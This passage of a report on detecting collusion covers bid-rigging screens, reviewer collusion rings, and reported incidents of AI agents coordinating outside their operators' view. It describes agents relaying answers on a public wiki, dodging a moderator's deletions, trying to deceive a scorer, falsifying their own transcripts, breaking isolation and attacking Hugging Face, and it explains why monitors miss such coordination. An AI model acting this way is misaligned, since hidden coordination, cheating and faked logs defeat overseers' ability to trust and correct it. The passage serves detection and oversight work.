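The two thresholds flagged 80 contracts, or 28%. Only 17 firms had bid for at least a tenth of these, and the same 17 came up under stricter thresholds that flagged just 38 contracts. The researchers then counted how often each pair of firms had bid for the same flagged contract, and repeatedly narrowed the list to firms that met regularly. One of the two groups they found had six members. The table leaves out firm 1, which left the market in 2006 after a merger:

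| | Flagged contracts it bid for | Firm 2 also bid | Firm 3 also bid | Firm 4 also bid | Firm 5 also bid | Firm 6 also bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 2 | 17 | | 82% | 94% | 53% | 88% |
| Firm 3 | 45 | 31% | | 40% | 24% | 38% |
| Firm 4 | 23 | 70% | 78% | | 52% | 83% |
| Firm 5 | 14 | 64% | 79% | 86% | | 86% |
| Firm 6 | 20 | 75% | 85% | 95% | 60% | |

Firm 3 has lower percentages because it is much larger and works across most of the canton. The other four won flagged contracts only in one region, which Imhof and colleagues call region A. The six firms together won 19 of the 21 flagged contracts there.

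Geography could explain why the firms so often bid for the same contracts. Only six companies based in region A specialised in road construction, and hills separate the region from much of the canton, so honest firms there would also keep bidding against one another. For smaller contracts, the buyer also chooses which firms to invite. The co-bidding table can therefore be used to identify possible cartel members, but the evidence that a cartel existed comes mainly from the prices.

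To look for firms taking turns, Imhof and colleagues rescaled the bids in each tender so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1, then compared the six firms' bids in pairs. In the invented tender with independent firms, the runner-up would score 0.11. In region A, none of the group's losing bids was much below 0.4. They acknowledge that this was partly a result of selection, because they had already chosen contracts with a large gap between the lowest bid and the others. The balance of wins is more informative. When two of the firms bid for the same contracts, each had apparently helped the other win about equally often, as they would if they were repaying favours.

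The screen could also have flagged some tenders just because they had few bids. A high relative distance is more common by chance when there are few bids, and for 63 of the 80 flagged contracts, buyers had invited the bidders, usually only four or five firms. Imhof and colleagues found that the link between the number of bids and their two measures disappeared once they removed the flagged contracts. But removing the most extreme tenders would also weaken a link that had nothing to do with collusion. Their comparison of regions answers the objection better. Tenders in region A had about as many bidders and were about as large as those elsewhere, so neither the number of bidders nor contract size explains why so many flagged contracts were there.

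### What the search of the offices added

WEKO opened an investigation on 15 April 2013 and began searching offices the next day. Two firms under investigation then confessed in return for leniency. According to WEKO (2016), eight firms had rigged several hundred public and private tenders between 2002 and mid-2009. They met regularly to go through lists of upcoming projects, and if they agreed on a winner, the others bid higher. WEKO imposed fines of about 5 million francs in total but did not fine the first firm to confess.

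*B-6808/2016* (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2025), a judgment of Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court, describes the documents. The firms met every two to four weeks, and before each meeting they marked the projects they wanted with one or two stars. One firm, Hagedorn, kept its own list with an "S" for *Schutz* (protection) beside projects where the others had agreed to bid higher. It wrote "TS", for partial protection, when an outsider was also likely to bid.

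The court could use these records to answer questions that the bids left open. Four firms submitted an expert report to argue that any agreement had probably ended by March 2008, and that something else had caused the changes in their bidding. The court examined a project list from a meeting on 16 April 2009 and compared the handwritten notes on it with what the firms did afterwards. It upheld the finding against Hagedorn but reduced the firm's fine to about 57% of the original amount, partly because the appeal had taken nine years. Hagedorn's case has since gone to the Federal Supreme Court.

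The investigation confirmed that the screen had flagged a real cartel, but it doesn't establish the screen's error rate. The study reports no verdict on the 59 flagged contracts outside region A, some of which may have been honest. The screen may also have missed members of the cartel. WEKO first investigated six of the eight firms it later sanctioned and added the other two in October 2013.

Later studies measured error rates by applying machine learning to known cartels. In railway construction, *On suspicious tracks* (2023) found that the coefficient of variation was highly predictive. *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (2021) classified groups of firms instead of single tenders. It correctly classified 86.9% to 90.5% of the Swiss groups and 84.8% to 90.1% of the Italian ones. With an error rate of roughly 10% to 15%, most flags would be wrong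 in a market where cartels are rare. The cartels in these tests had also already been caught, and undetected ones may be better at disguising their bids.

The typical level of the measures differed widely between countries, but bid rigging moved them in the same direction and by a similar proportion. The study suggests looking more closely at a market when the spread of bids falls by half. An operator of an agent market could check for such a fall by comparing current bids with its own past records, and would not need a threshold such as 0.06 from another market.

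### How reviewers get each other's papers

Computer science conferences usually recruit reviewers from the people who submit papers. Before the organisers assign the papers, reviewers "bid" by marking those they would like to review. Members of a collusion ring bid for one another's papers and then recommend accepting them.

In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested whether bids and authorship alone could reveal collusion rings. They assigned papers with a formula based on one that a large conference used in 2016. Each reviewer gets a score for how closely their past work matches a paper, and a bid doubles that score. A ring member with a score of 0.3 who bids therefore gets 0.6 and outranks an honest reviewer who has a score of 0.5 but didn't bid. The software then finds the assignment with the highest total score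 that gives each paper three reviewers and each reviewer at most six papers.

Jecmen and colleagues used two datasets. AAMAS contains real bids from a 2021 conference on AI agents, with 526 papers and 596 reviewers. It doesn't include authorship, so the researchers reconstructed it from declared conflicts of interest. S2ORC has 2,446 real papers and 2,483 reviewers, but its bids are synthetic. The researchers assumed that neither dataset contained real colluders.

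They turned the bids into a graph with a link from one reviewer to another whenever the first had bid for at least one of the second's papers. The density of a group of *k* reviewers is

$$\gamma=\frac{\text{links within the group}}{k(k-1)}$$

Ten reviewers can have 90 links, so a group with 72 of them has a density of 80%. The researchers also calculated bid density, the share of possible bids on the group's papers that its members made.

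Honest groups can be very dense, presumably because specialists in a small field want to read each other's work. S2ORC contained many honest groups of 12 with a link density of at least 90%. In AAMAS, some groups of five honest reviewers had a bid density of 80%. No algorithm could distinguish a ring of the same size and density from these groups.

### Why larger groups can hide a ring

Even a ring that is denser than any honest group of its size can be hard to find, because the algorithm isn't given the ring's size. It has to compare a small, very dense group with larger, looser ones.

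One standard method searches for the group with the most links per member. A ring of ten in which everyone bids for everyone else's work has 90 links, or 9 per member. But if 100 honest reviewers have each bid for papers by ten others in the group, they have 10 links per member, and the method returns them instead of the ring. In the tests, this method kept returning groups that were far too large.

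Another method subtracts a third of the possible links from the actual number. The ring of ten then scores 90 − 30 = 60. An honest group of 30 with half of its 870 possible links scores 435 − 290 = 145, which is still higher than the ring's score. TellTail, a method that had found fake followers on Twitter, compares each group with what would happen if the links were shuffled at random while everyone kept the same number of links. It performed best by far on the AAMAS graph of reviewers.

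To test the methods, Jecmen and colleagues picked reviewers at random, added bids between them until the group reached a chosen density, and ran each algorithm. They did this 50 times for each combination of group size and density. In an earlier mock conference, people playing colluders had most often chosen this dense bidding, so the planted rings were reasonably realistic in that respect. Real colluders may be harder to find, though, because they probably share a field and have honest reasons to bid for each other's papers.

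### Rings that no algorithm found

The researchers measured success by overlap, which is the number of reviewers on both the true list of colluders and the algorithm's list, divided by the number on at least one of the lists. If an algorithm names ten people and five of them belong to a ring of ten, the overlap is 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. When ten colluders bid for all of one another's papers, the best algorithm's average overlap was only 31%.

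Large, dense rings were easier to find. In the AAMAS data, two algorithms did very well on rings of at least 20 members with a bid density of 80% or more, but both failed completely on a ring of 14 even when its members had made every possible bid. The algorithms generally did worse on S2ORC.

Rings could still get a good deal of what they wanted without being dense enough to stand out:

| Dataset | Ring size | Density | Ring's papers with a colluding reviewer | Members with at least one such paper |
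|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAMAS | 16 | 80% of bids | 30% | 54% |
| S2ORC | 12 | 90% of links | 21% | 34% |
| S2ORC | 14 | 80% of links | 22% | 35% |
| S2ORC | 26 | 80% of bids | 26% | 42% |

If AAMAS had assigned reviewers at random, about 7% of the papers by a ring of 16 colluding reviewers would have gone to another member of the ring. Bidding raised that rate about fourfold. The study measured assignments rather than acceptances, and a colluder would still be only one of a paper's three reviewers.

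### Why the road builders were easier to catch

Honest groups were densely connected in both cases, so a search for firms that often bid together could have failed in Switzerland too. Imhof and colleagues avoided this by looking for suspicious prices first, then using co-bidding only to identify the firms behind them. Jecmen and colleagues deliberately gave their algorithms no information comparable to prices, but they suggest adding some, such as how well each paper matches the reviewer's past work. This would make a ring member stand out for bidding on a colleague's paper far outside their own field, which the graph can't show.

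The road builders also had to change their behaviour more than colluding reviewers do. A firm giving up a contract had to bid high enough to lose but not absurdly high, and the cartel needed its members to do this repeatedly. Firms 4 and 6, for example, met on 19 flagged contracts. A colluding reviewer only has to mark some extra papers, which honest reviewers do all the time, and each reviewing dataset covers a single round of bidding.

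Once a group came under suspicion, access to documents made the largest difference to what happened next. WEKO could search offices and offer leniency, so the screen only had to justify opening a case, which is also how Karagök and Müller describe its purpose. Conference organisers can't search a reviewer's home, and a false accusation can ruin a career. Jecmen and colleagues therefore call for a thorough manual investigation before organisers act against anyone.

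The two studies also set different standards for success. The Swiss screen succeeded in one case, which became known because the screen worked, while the reviewer study counted every failure. The reviewer study's average overlap of 31% could mean an algorithm finds the whole ring in about three trials out of ten and nothing in the rest, or gets almost half the names right every time. Either result might be useful to an investigator who could check the names against private messages.

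An operator who runs all the agents in a system is more like WEKO, because it can read their stored messages and give suspected pairs test jobs. The operator of an open market may see only bids and payments, which makes its position more like that of the conference organisers. It can still make collusion less profitable without identifying anyone. Some conferences assign reviewers partly at random, and one large AI conference in 2021 prevented pairs of reviewers from being assigned each other's papers. These measures may also give honest reviewers papers that suit them less well.

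## OpenAI agents on a German wiki: testing a log for coordination

The Swiss road builders and the planted reviewers left evidence in records that buyers and conferences already kept, but agents can also coordinate in places their operator doesn't monitor. In spring 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents coordinated on a small public wiki unrelated to their tasks. Researchers later published the wiki's log of every edit, so anyone can now test this case with the kinds of statistics this report describes.

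### What happened

DSEWiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* puts its traffic before the incident at about 20 edits in a decade. On 4 September 2026, the Nightingale Collective, a group of AI safety researchers, reported that agents had posted there about 18,000 times under more than 3,700 names. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives most of these dates from the report:

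| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents make test edits on another wiki |
| 24 May | Agents begin posting collections of links on DSEWiki |
| 2 June | A volunteer moderator notices and starts deleting their pages |
| 16 June | Activity jumps, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 19 June | Agents notice that the moderator is deleting pages in alphabetical order and create backups with names starting in "ZZZ" |
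| 21 June | Visitors with internet addresses linked to OpenAI first appear |
| 22 June | The agents' activity stops |
| 1 and 2 July | Agents make a last burst of edits on a different topic |

The agents did timed web research in several rounds. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI-KI missbrauchte deutschsprachiges Wiki für Austausch*, they had much less time from the second round on, and some received questions that other agents had already answered. An agent could therefore post its answer for a later one to copy. *Немецкая википедия была лишь «верхушкой айсберга»* (2026), a Russian account of the investigation, reports that the later agents submitted such answers almost instantly. It also reports that the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created nearly 400.

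About half of the names referred to OpenAI, and 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI uses. Many other companies also rent servers from Azure, so the shared address range was weak evidence by itself. The visits from OpenAI's addresses a day before the activity stopped were stronger evidence.

OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that the agents were its own, two days after it began releasing a new model. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter, cites unnamed sources who say that company officials had known about the wiki for weeks. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI said it had not disclosed the activity because this did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already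 reported. On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would disclose such cases in future and described six others.

### Seven signals

The Nightingale researchers based their account mainly on what the agents wrote. In a single-author preprint from October, *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) used their published data to look for statistical signs of coordination. The main analysis covers 13,692 revisions (saved edits) by 3,102 agents on 4,027 pages, treating each name as one agent.

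Murtuza checked every revision for seven signals:

| Signal | What counts | Share of revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | A different agent made the previous edit to the page, less than 24 hours earlier | 61.9% |
| Communication | The text contains words the agents used when passing on answers, such as "relay" or "confirmed" | 31.6% |
| Discovery | The edit creates a page | 29.2% |
| Adaptation | The edit comes within seven days of a deletion on the same page | 3.0% |
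| Exploitation | The edit cites a web address, and the log has a success event for the page at about the same time | 0.7% |
| Persistence | The edit restores a page that the moderator had deleted | 0.45% |
| Probe | The edit appears to be a test or check | 0% |

A revision can have several signals. In an earlier version, each revision got only one label, from the first rule it matched. The broad coordination rule came early and matched so many revisions that four rarer categories had a count of zero.

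The "coordination" signal can appear without any coordination, since two agents that edit a page on the same day may not know of each other. Based on Murtuza's figures for how often signals occur together, a different agent had made the previous edit in about 89% of edits to existing pages that contain relay vocabulary, and in 87% of those that don't. The signal therefore hardly distinguishes agents that were passing on answers from agents that were doing something else.

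### A result that was bound to be significant

A better approach is to test whether different agents edited the same pages at similar times more often than they would by chance. In a permutation test, the analyst counts how often this happened in the real data, then randomly reassigns the agents' names among the edits and counts again. Repeating the shuffle thousands of times shows how unusual the real count is. Each shuffle keeps each agent's number of edits and each page's history the same, and changes only which agent is named on each edit.

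Murtuza's first version of the test found overwhelming evidence of coordination, and it was wrong. A small example shows why. Suppose agents P, Q and R edit one page on the same day, in the order P, Q, P, R. The four edits form six pairs:

| Pair of edits | Agents | Different agents? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | P, Q | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | P, P | No |
| 1 and 4 | P, R | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | Q, P | Yes |
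| 2 and 4 | Q, R | Yes |
| 3 and 4 | P, R | Yes |

The correct count is five cross-agent pairs out of six. Every shuffle of the names gives the same count, because P's two edits always form exactly one same-agent pair. The test therefore correctly finds no evidence of coordination.

Now suppose the analyst first removes the pair with the same agent on both sides, so that the five remaining pairs are all cross-agent. When the analyst shuffles the names, P's two edits usually land on one of these five pairs, and the cross-agent count drops to four. Only one shuffle in six puts them back on the removed pair and matches the real count of five, and no shuffle can exceed it. With five such pages, each shuffled separately, the chance of matching the real total falls to one in 7,776, so five pages with nothing unusual about them would look like strong evidence of coordination.

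The same thing happened on the wiki. Murtuza had reused code for drawing a network of different agents, and that code discarded same-agent pairs before the test began. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs were cross-agent, and none of the 2,000 shuffles matched that. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme by chance alone, was 0.0005. Murtuza found the error after noticing that the number of cross-agent pairs equaled the total number of pairs.

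An analyst can catch this kind of mistake without such luck by shuffling the names once at the start, then running the whole analysis on the shuffled data. The shuffle removes any coordination, so a sound test should rarely find any, but the circular test would still give a p-value of about 0.0005.

### The corrected test

In the corrected version, Murtuza chose the pairs without looking at the names. Two edits formed a pair if they were on the same page and no more than 24 hours apart. The main test included only agents with at least five edits and left out the busiest pages, leaving 6,467 revisions by 606 agents.

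Of the 27,162 pairs, 24,052 (88.55%) were cross-agent, significantly fewer than in the shuffled data. Agents had edited the same page repeatedly in one sitting more often than chance would predict, which Murtuza attributes mainly to single agents building long pages of links.

If all 606 agents were equally active, two edits drawn at random would belong to the same agent about once in 606 draws, so about 99.8% of pairs would be cross-agent. This is Simpson's measure of diversity again, with edits divided among agents instead of interactions divided among partners. Some agents on the wiki were much busier than others, which lowers the chance level somewhat. But for chance alone to produce a cross-agent share of 88.55%, the edits would have to be as concentrated as if fewer than nine agents had shared them equally.

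By chance alone, 99.8% of pairs would be cross-agent, which leaves almost no room to detect coordination. Only about 45 of the 27,162 pairs would be same-agent pairs, so even perfect coordination could add only 45 cross-agent pairs. Fifteen agents that each saved a page three times in a day would offset that increase by creating three same-agent pairs each. The real data had 3,110 same-agent pairs. Murtuza acknowledges that the test has limited power to detect moderate coordination among so many agents, but ordinary editing sessions would hide even a great deal of coordination.

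The p-value of 0.0009995 also says less than its precision suggests. The usual formula is

$$p=\frac{b+1}{N+1}$$

where *N* is the number of shuffles and *b* is the number that were at least as extreme as the real data. With 2,000 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 1/2,001, which is the 0.0005 of the faulty test. A two-sided test, which looks for deviations in either direction, doubles it to 2/2,001, or 0.0009995. Both of Murtuza's results are the smallest their tests could produce. They show that no shuffle was as extreme as the real data, and nothing about how much stronger the evidence might be.

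This limit matters more to an operator who tests many pairs of agents. Keeping false flags rare among half a million pairs required a p-value threshold of about one in ten million for each pair. A two-sided permutation test would need about 20 million shuffles per pair to reach it.

### How agents can relay answers and still fail the test

The result is compatible with the evidence that agents were openly passing answers to one another. Murtuza counted 4,320 revisions (31.6% of the total) that used language typical of relaying. One reads "R3 confirmed, urgent status request for next cohort", where R3 is the third round of questions.

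The test counts edits, but an agent can copy an answer from a page without editing it. Suppose one agent answers five questions and adds each answer to its own page in a separate edit. Fifty later agents read the page and submit the answers. The edit log contains five revisions by one agent, which form ten same-agent pairs and no cross-agent pairs. This would count as evidence against coordination under the test, even though 50 agents had cheated with another agent's help. Some of the editing sessions that Murtuza found may have been this kind of relaying.

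When Murtuza grouped agents by their signals, the larger group had a much higher rate of communication, but the smaller group made far more edits and had far more connections in the network. An investigator who started with the busiest and best-connected agents would therefore have found the link collectors before most of the agents passing on answers.

The 31.6% figure depends on which words are on the search list. Murtuza's first list had general terms such as "message", "reply" and "contact", and it matched only 33 revisions. The count stayed at 33 after Murtuza restored 3,175 revisions that an earlier filter had removed. These included revisions to the wiki's front page, where the agents had written many of the messages quoted in the original report. The unchanged count made Murtuza suspicious enough to read a sample, which showed that the agents used their own jargon. The word "relay"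 alone appeared in 2,868 revisions.

Murtuza then checked 132 of the revisions matched by the new list and found that each contained at least one of the more reliable terms. But the list used to select the revisions included those terms, so this check is partly circular too. It doesn't show how many of the matched revisions passed on an answer, or how many relays used words outside the list, so the true share could be higher or lower than 31.6%. There is no reasonable doubt that the agents relayed some answers, because anyone can read the messages.

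### Agents that appear only briefly

The average name in the data made 4.4 edits. Requiring a minimum number of edits per name, the usual protection against noisy statistics, would therefore have removed much of the behaviour worth finding.

Murtuza's first analysis dropped agents with few edits before looking for signs of persistence. Suppose an agent with two edits creates a page, the moderator deletes it, and an agent with one edit restores it. A five-edit minimum would remove both agents and their edits, so the analysis couldn't match the deletion to any page history or detect the restoration.

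The filter was one of several causes of the zero count. The files recorded page names in different formats, so none of the 5,217 deletions matched an edit until Murtuza fixed the mismatch. The analysis also searched for a type of log entry that didn't exist. A separate tag in the data linked 67 restorations to the deletions they followed, and Murtuza could attach 62 of these restorations to a particular revision.

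Those 62 revisions came from 53 agents, so at least 44 of the agents restored a page exactly once. An analyst can see the persistence only by counting restorations by page or for the whole site, rather than by agent. As with partners that send only a few jobs, an operator can pool short-lived agents, for example by task or starting time. The minimum length can still apply to statistics that need a long record, as long as the analyst calculates the other signals first.

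The filter also affected the permutation test. Murtuza repeated it with different minimums, and the number of same-agent and cross-agent pairs follows from the published percentages:

| Minimum edits per agent | All pairs | Cross-agent pairs | Same-agent pairs | Cross-agent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61,784 | 58,306 | 3,478 | 94.37% |
| 3 | 42,362 | 38,956 | 3,406 | 91.96% |
| 5 | 27,162 | 24,052 | 3,110 | 88.55% |
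| 10 | 9,306 | 7,324 | 1,982 | 78.70% |

Most of the fall in the cross-agent share, up to a minimum of five edits per agent, occurs because the filter removes agents with few edits. An agent with one edit can't form a pair with itself, so removing it removes only cross-agent pairs. Raising the minimum from one to five eliminated more than half of the cross-agent pairs but only a tenth of the same-agent ones. This explanation is simpler than Murtuza's suggestion that the share falls because prolific agents return to their own pages more often.

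The agents chose their own names, so one agent could use several names, and several agents could share one. If an agent signed consecutive edits with two different names, the test would count them as a cross-agent pair. dpa-AFX reports that agents opened an account with nearly the same name as a site administrator. OpenAI could avoid these problems by using its own identifier for each run, but an outside analyst has only the names.

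### Eight busy pages

Most wikis have a few pages that nearly every visitor edits, such as the front page or a page for practice edits. Murtuza excluded eight of these hub pages from the main permutation test. Including them changed the result dramatically:

| | Pages | Pairs | Cross-agent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the eight hub pages | 2,647 | 27,162 | 88.55% |
| With them | 2,655 | 556,513 | 95.17% |

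The eight pages were 0.3% of all pages but produced 95% of the pairs, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of edits. Ten edits to a page in one day form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. A test on all the pages would therefore mostly measure who visited the front page.

At first, Murtuza removed the hub pages from the whole analysis, which was also a mistake. The front page had 2,327 revisions by 342 agents. The agents had replaced its contents with their own links and data, and the moderator had restored it at least nine times. It was one of the most important pages for understanding the incident, although it was the least useful for counting pairs. In the final version, Murtuza kept it for the seven signals and left it out only when counting pairs. Another option is to calculate the cross-agent share for each page and then average the pages, so that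 a busy page counts no more than a quiet one.

Orchestrators and shared libraries are hubs of the same kind, so pair counts in a multi-agent system need the same treatment.

### Did deleting pages work?

Murtuza also compared the number of edits to a page in the seven days before and after each deletion. Pages averaged 0.6 fewer edits afterwards (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁰⁷), which Murtuza takes as a sign that deletion usually discouraged further activity.

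The p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the fall in edits, but there are others. A page must have edits before anyone can delete it, and the moderator was looking for pages that agents had recently written, so edits would probably fall afterwards even if deletion had no effect on the agents. The agents had also begun to continue their work on backup pages with different names, which would appear as a decline in a count for the original page. For deletions shortly before 22 June, the following week also includes the day when all activity stopped.

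The moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order, which allows a fairer comparison. On a given day, an analyst could compare the agents whose pages had just been deleted with those whose pages came next in the alphabet and were still up. The two groups should otherwise be similar, at least before 19 June, when the agents noticed the order and started choosing names to avoid it. If deletion discouraged the agents, the first group should have become less active across the whole site than the second.

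### What OpenAI could have measured

OpenAI intended the agents to read the web, not to write to each other. A graph of permitted exchanges between them would therefore have had no edges, making partner concentration impossible to calculate. The agents' task results would have been more useful, because OpenAI knew which agents had received the same questions.

If agents work independently, the twentieth agent to receive a question should do no better than the first. Suppose the first agents to receive each of 50 questions get 20 right, in a median of 90 seconds, and agents that receive the same questions a day later get 42 right, in a median of four seconds. Easier questions can't explain the difference, because both groups received the same ones.

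The agents could have become better at the task, since OpenAI may have been training the model between runs, though the Nightingale researchers were unsure whether the tasks were for training or testing. Training should improve results on new questions as well as old ones, while copied answers help only with old ones. Shared mistakes would also be evidence of copying. If an early agent posts an unusual wrong answer and 30 later agents submit it, they probably copied it, unless the same model also tends to make that mistake without web access.

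OpenAI could also have checked which sites the agents visited. Willison infers that their web traffic passed through a proxy server run by the company, which would have been a natural place to record it. Thousands of agents visiting an almost abandoned wiki for German programmers would have stood out in a list of destinations, even without a record of what they did there. Many agents with the same question will visit the same government database for good reasons, but this wiki was an unlikely source for questions about American construction wages, the subject of one of the backup pages.

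One site's log shows only part of the agents' activity. Reuters later reported that the agents had used at least ten other sites as message boards. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), a group of volunteers traced likely activity to at least 14, though much of this remains unconfirmed. One volunteer, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, found new sites by having his own agent search for the odd names and repeated phrases in the published data. The agents' wording was a better guide to other sites than any statistic from the wiki's log, which only covers the wiki itself.

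### The Hugging Face message board

A similar case in July 2026 involved a message board inside OpenAI's own systems. The company had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what followed. The investigation was done for METR, which evaluates AI models, with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

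In DeepMind's mathematics run, agents spread their cheat through channels the researchers had given them, so the researchers could read the messages. OpenAI had given these agents no channel for communicating, so statistics on permitted exchanges would again have shown nothing.

The agents' test scores might not have revealed much either. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and within hours they had found a way to produce the answers. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had got them, so they spent days trying to deceive it. An operator watching for a suspicious rise in success might therefore not have seen one until most of the incident was over.

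The investigators found in the board's messages a structure that resembled a company's. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods, and other agents passed its work on. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it (30%, Wilson interval 17% to 48%), so its influence was considerable but hard to measure precisely. Counting only its direct messages would have understated that influence.

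Even this record was incomplete, because the agents also used smaller boards and a small part of their communication was missing from the data. The agents had also researched how to falsify the transcripts of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale. An operator who relies on logs made inside an agent's environment therefore needs to compare them with records made outside it, such as network traffic or the server's list of commands.

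## Bidders that look competitive one at a time

OpenAI's agents coordinated in messages that anyone could read, but agents bidding in an auction may leave no messages. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, preprint, July 2026) describes agents whose bids look competitive when an operator checks each agent separately. The seller still earns less because the bids rise and fall together.

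### The same bids in a different order

Suppose agents A and B compete in five auctions, and the higher bidder wins and pays its bid. B bids 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 once each in all three cases below, and only the order changes:

| Auction | A's bid | B moves with A | B is unrelated to A | B moves against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 9 |
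| 5 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Average bid | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Seller's average revenue | | 8.0 | 8.8 | 9.2 |

B's marginal distribution, the pattern of its bids taken alone, is the same in all three cases. The joint distribution, which also describes which of B's bids coincide with which of A's, differs between them. The seller's revenue depends on the joint distribution because when A and B bid low in the same auction, the seller has no higher bid to accept.

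The same is true if each agent is equally likely to bid any amount between 0 and 1. If the two always bid the same amount, the highest bid is simply that amount, and its average is 1/2. If they bid independently, the chance that both bids are below *x* is *x*², so the average highest bid is

$$\int_0^1 (1-x^2)\,dx=\frac{2}{3}$$

If their bids move in opposite directions, one bids *u* whenever the other bids 1 − *u*. The higher bid is then equally likely to be anywhere between 1/2 and 1, so it averages 3/4.

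When the agents' bids move together, the seller's revenue is therefore 1/2, a quarter less than the 2/3 it would get from independent bidding. If the item is worth 1 to both agents, their combined profit rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If the agents instead took turns bidding high, the seller would gain, as long as each agent's own range of bids stayed the same. The Swiss road builders could profit from taking turns because they also changed the level of their bids.

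### Why a longer history doesn't help

If B's bids follow the same pattern whether or not it colludes, a test that uses only B's bidding history will flag B equally often in both cases. If the test flags 5% of honest bidders, it will also flag 5% of colluding ones. Collecting more of B's bids doesn't change this, because they follow the same pattern.

Suppose 10 agents out of 10,000 collude in this way. A test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 500 agents, and 0.1% of those would be colluders, the same share the operator would expect from picking 500 agents at random.

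Xu and colleagues checked the argument in simulated markets with eight bidders, two of whom colluded. One test combined six statistics on a single bidder's history, including the shape of its bids and any pattern over time. Even when the colluders coordinated perfectly for 20,000 rounds, it caught the colluder only 2% of the time. A test that compared pairs of bidders in the same data caught the colluders essentially every time.

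This argument doesn't cover an agent's win rate, because that depends on what its rivals bid. When two simulated colluders with highly correlated bids faced two outsiders, the colluders' combined share of wins fell from 50% to 48.7%, so each one's win rate fell from 25% to about 24.4%. An operator who knew the honest rate exactly would need about 35,000 auctions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

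Xu and colleagues claim only that the detection methods they know of in research on algorithmic collusion use one agent's price level. That claim doesn't cover cartel screens that compare several bidders. The Swiss screen, for example, measured the spread of all the bids in a tender, which shrinks when bids move together.

### When the argument holds

Xu and colleagues split each bid into a part that public information predicts and a remainder. Each colluder's remainder must have the same distribution as under competition, and only the relationship between the colluders' remainders can differ. If public information predicted every bid perfectly, colluders would have no remainder to coordinate.

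Whatever makes the remainders move together must also be new in each round, or each agent's own bids will show a pattern over time. In one simulation, half of the shared influence carried over from one round to the next, and the correlation between an agent's successive remainders was 0.40, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. An operator would have a good chance of detecting that within about 50 rounds. A news story that affects bids for a week could therefore create a detectable pattern in one agent's bids, while a shared reaction to the details of each new order might not.

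Collusion can reduce the seller's revenue without benefiting the colluders. Suppose two agents each value an item at 1 and bid between 0 and 1, and an outsider always bids 0.9. If the agents bid independently, at least one of them beats the outsider 19% of the time. If their bids move together, that falls to 10%, and both their combined profit and the seller's revenue fall. But moving together was profitable in every simulation where the outsiders' bids also varied unpredictably.

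The arrangement is also unstable if the colluders know about the shared influence and act selfishly. In Xu and colleagues' example, each agent would earn more by following the shared influence only half as far as its partner does. If both kept adjusting this way, they would end up ignoring the influence and competing. Agents that don't know they share an influence wouldn't be tempted to do this, but they might still drift towards competition if they learn from their profits.

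Another way to check a single agent's record is to measure its regret, which is how much more it could have earned by consistently replacing some of its prices with others. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) propose such an audit for sellers in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*. Xu and colleagues argue that it would miss their colluders too. Honest agents with unpredictable bids have some regret, and colluders had less in the simulations, so an audit lenient enough to pass the honest agents would also pass the colluders. Xu and colleagues haven't proved this for every market, and their argument depends on the honest agents' unpredictable bidding being a mistake rather than a response to private information.

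### Two deployments of one model

Agents' bids might move together without any plan because the agents run on the same language model. To test this, Xu and colleagues gave each of 20 models from 19 developers three different prompts, making 60 agents. The agents bid on the same synthetic orders for 200 rounds at each of five temperature settings, which control how randomly a model chooses its words.

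Two agents may bid high on the same order simply because the order is large. The researchers therefore predicted each bid from the order's features and compared only the remainders. With a simple prediction from two of the six features, at a temperature of 0.3, the average correlation was 0.110 between agents on the same model and 0.023 between agents on different models. Their strictest method used all six features, their squares and their combinations, and predicted each bid from data that excluded it:

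| Temperature | Same model | 95% interval | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | +0.070 | −0.025 to +0.154 | +0.006 |
| 0.3 | +0.053 | +0.030 to +0.078 | +0.0001 |
| 0.6 | +0.009 | −0.025 to +0.031 | +0.002 |
| 1.0 | −0.008 | −0.032 to +0.014 | +0.001 |
| 1.4 | −0.004 | −0.024 to +0.015 | −0.001 |

The main result, +0.053, comes from the only temperature at which the interval excludes zero. At that temperature, developer averages ranged from −0.05 to +0.17, so some models showed no sign of the effect.

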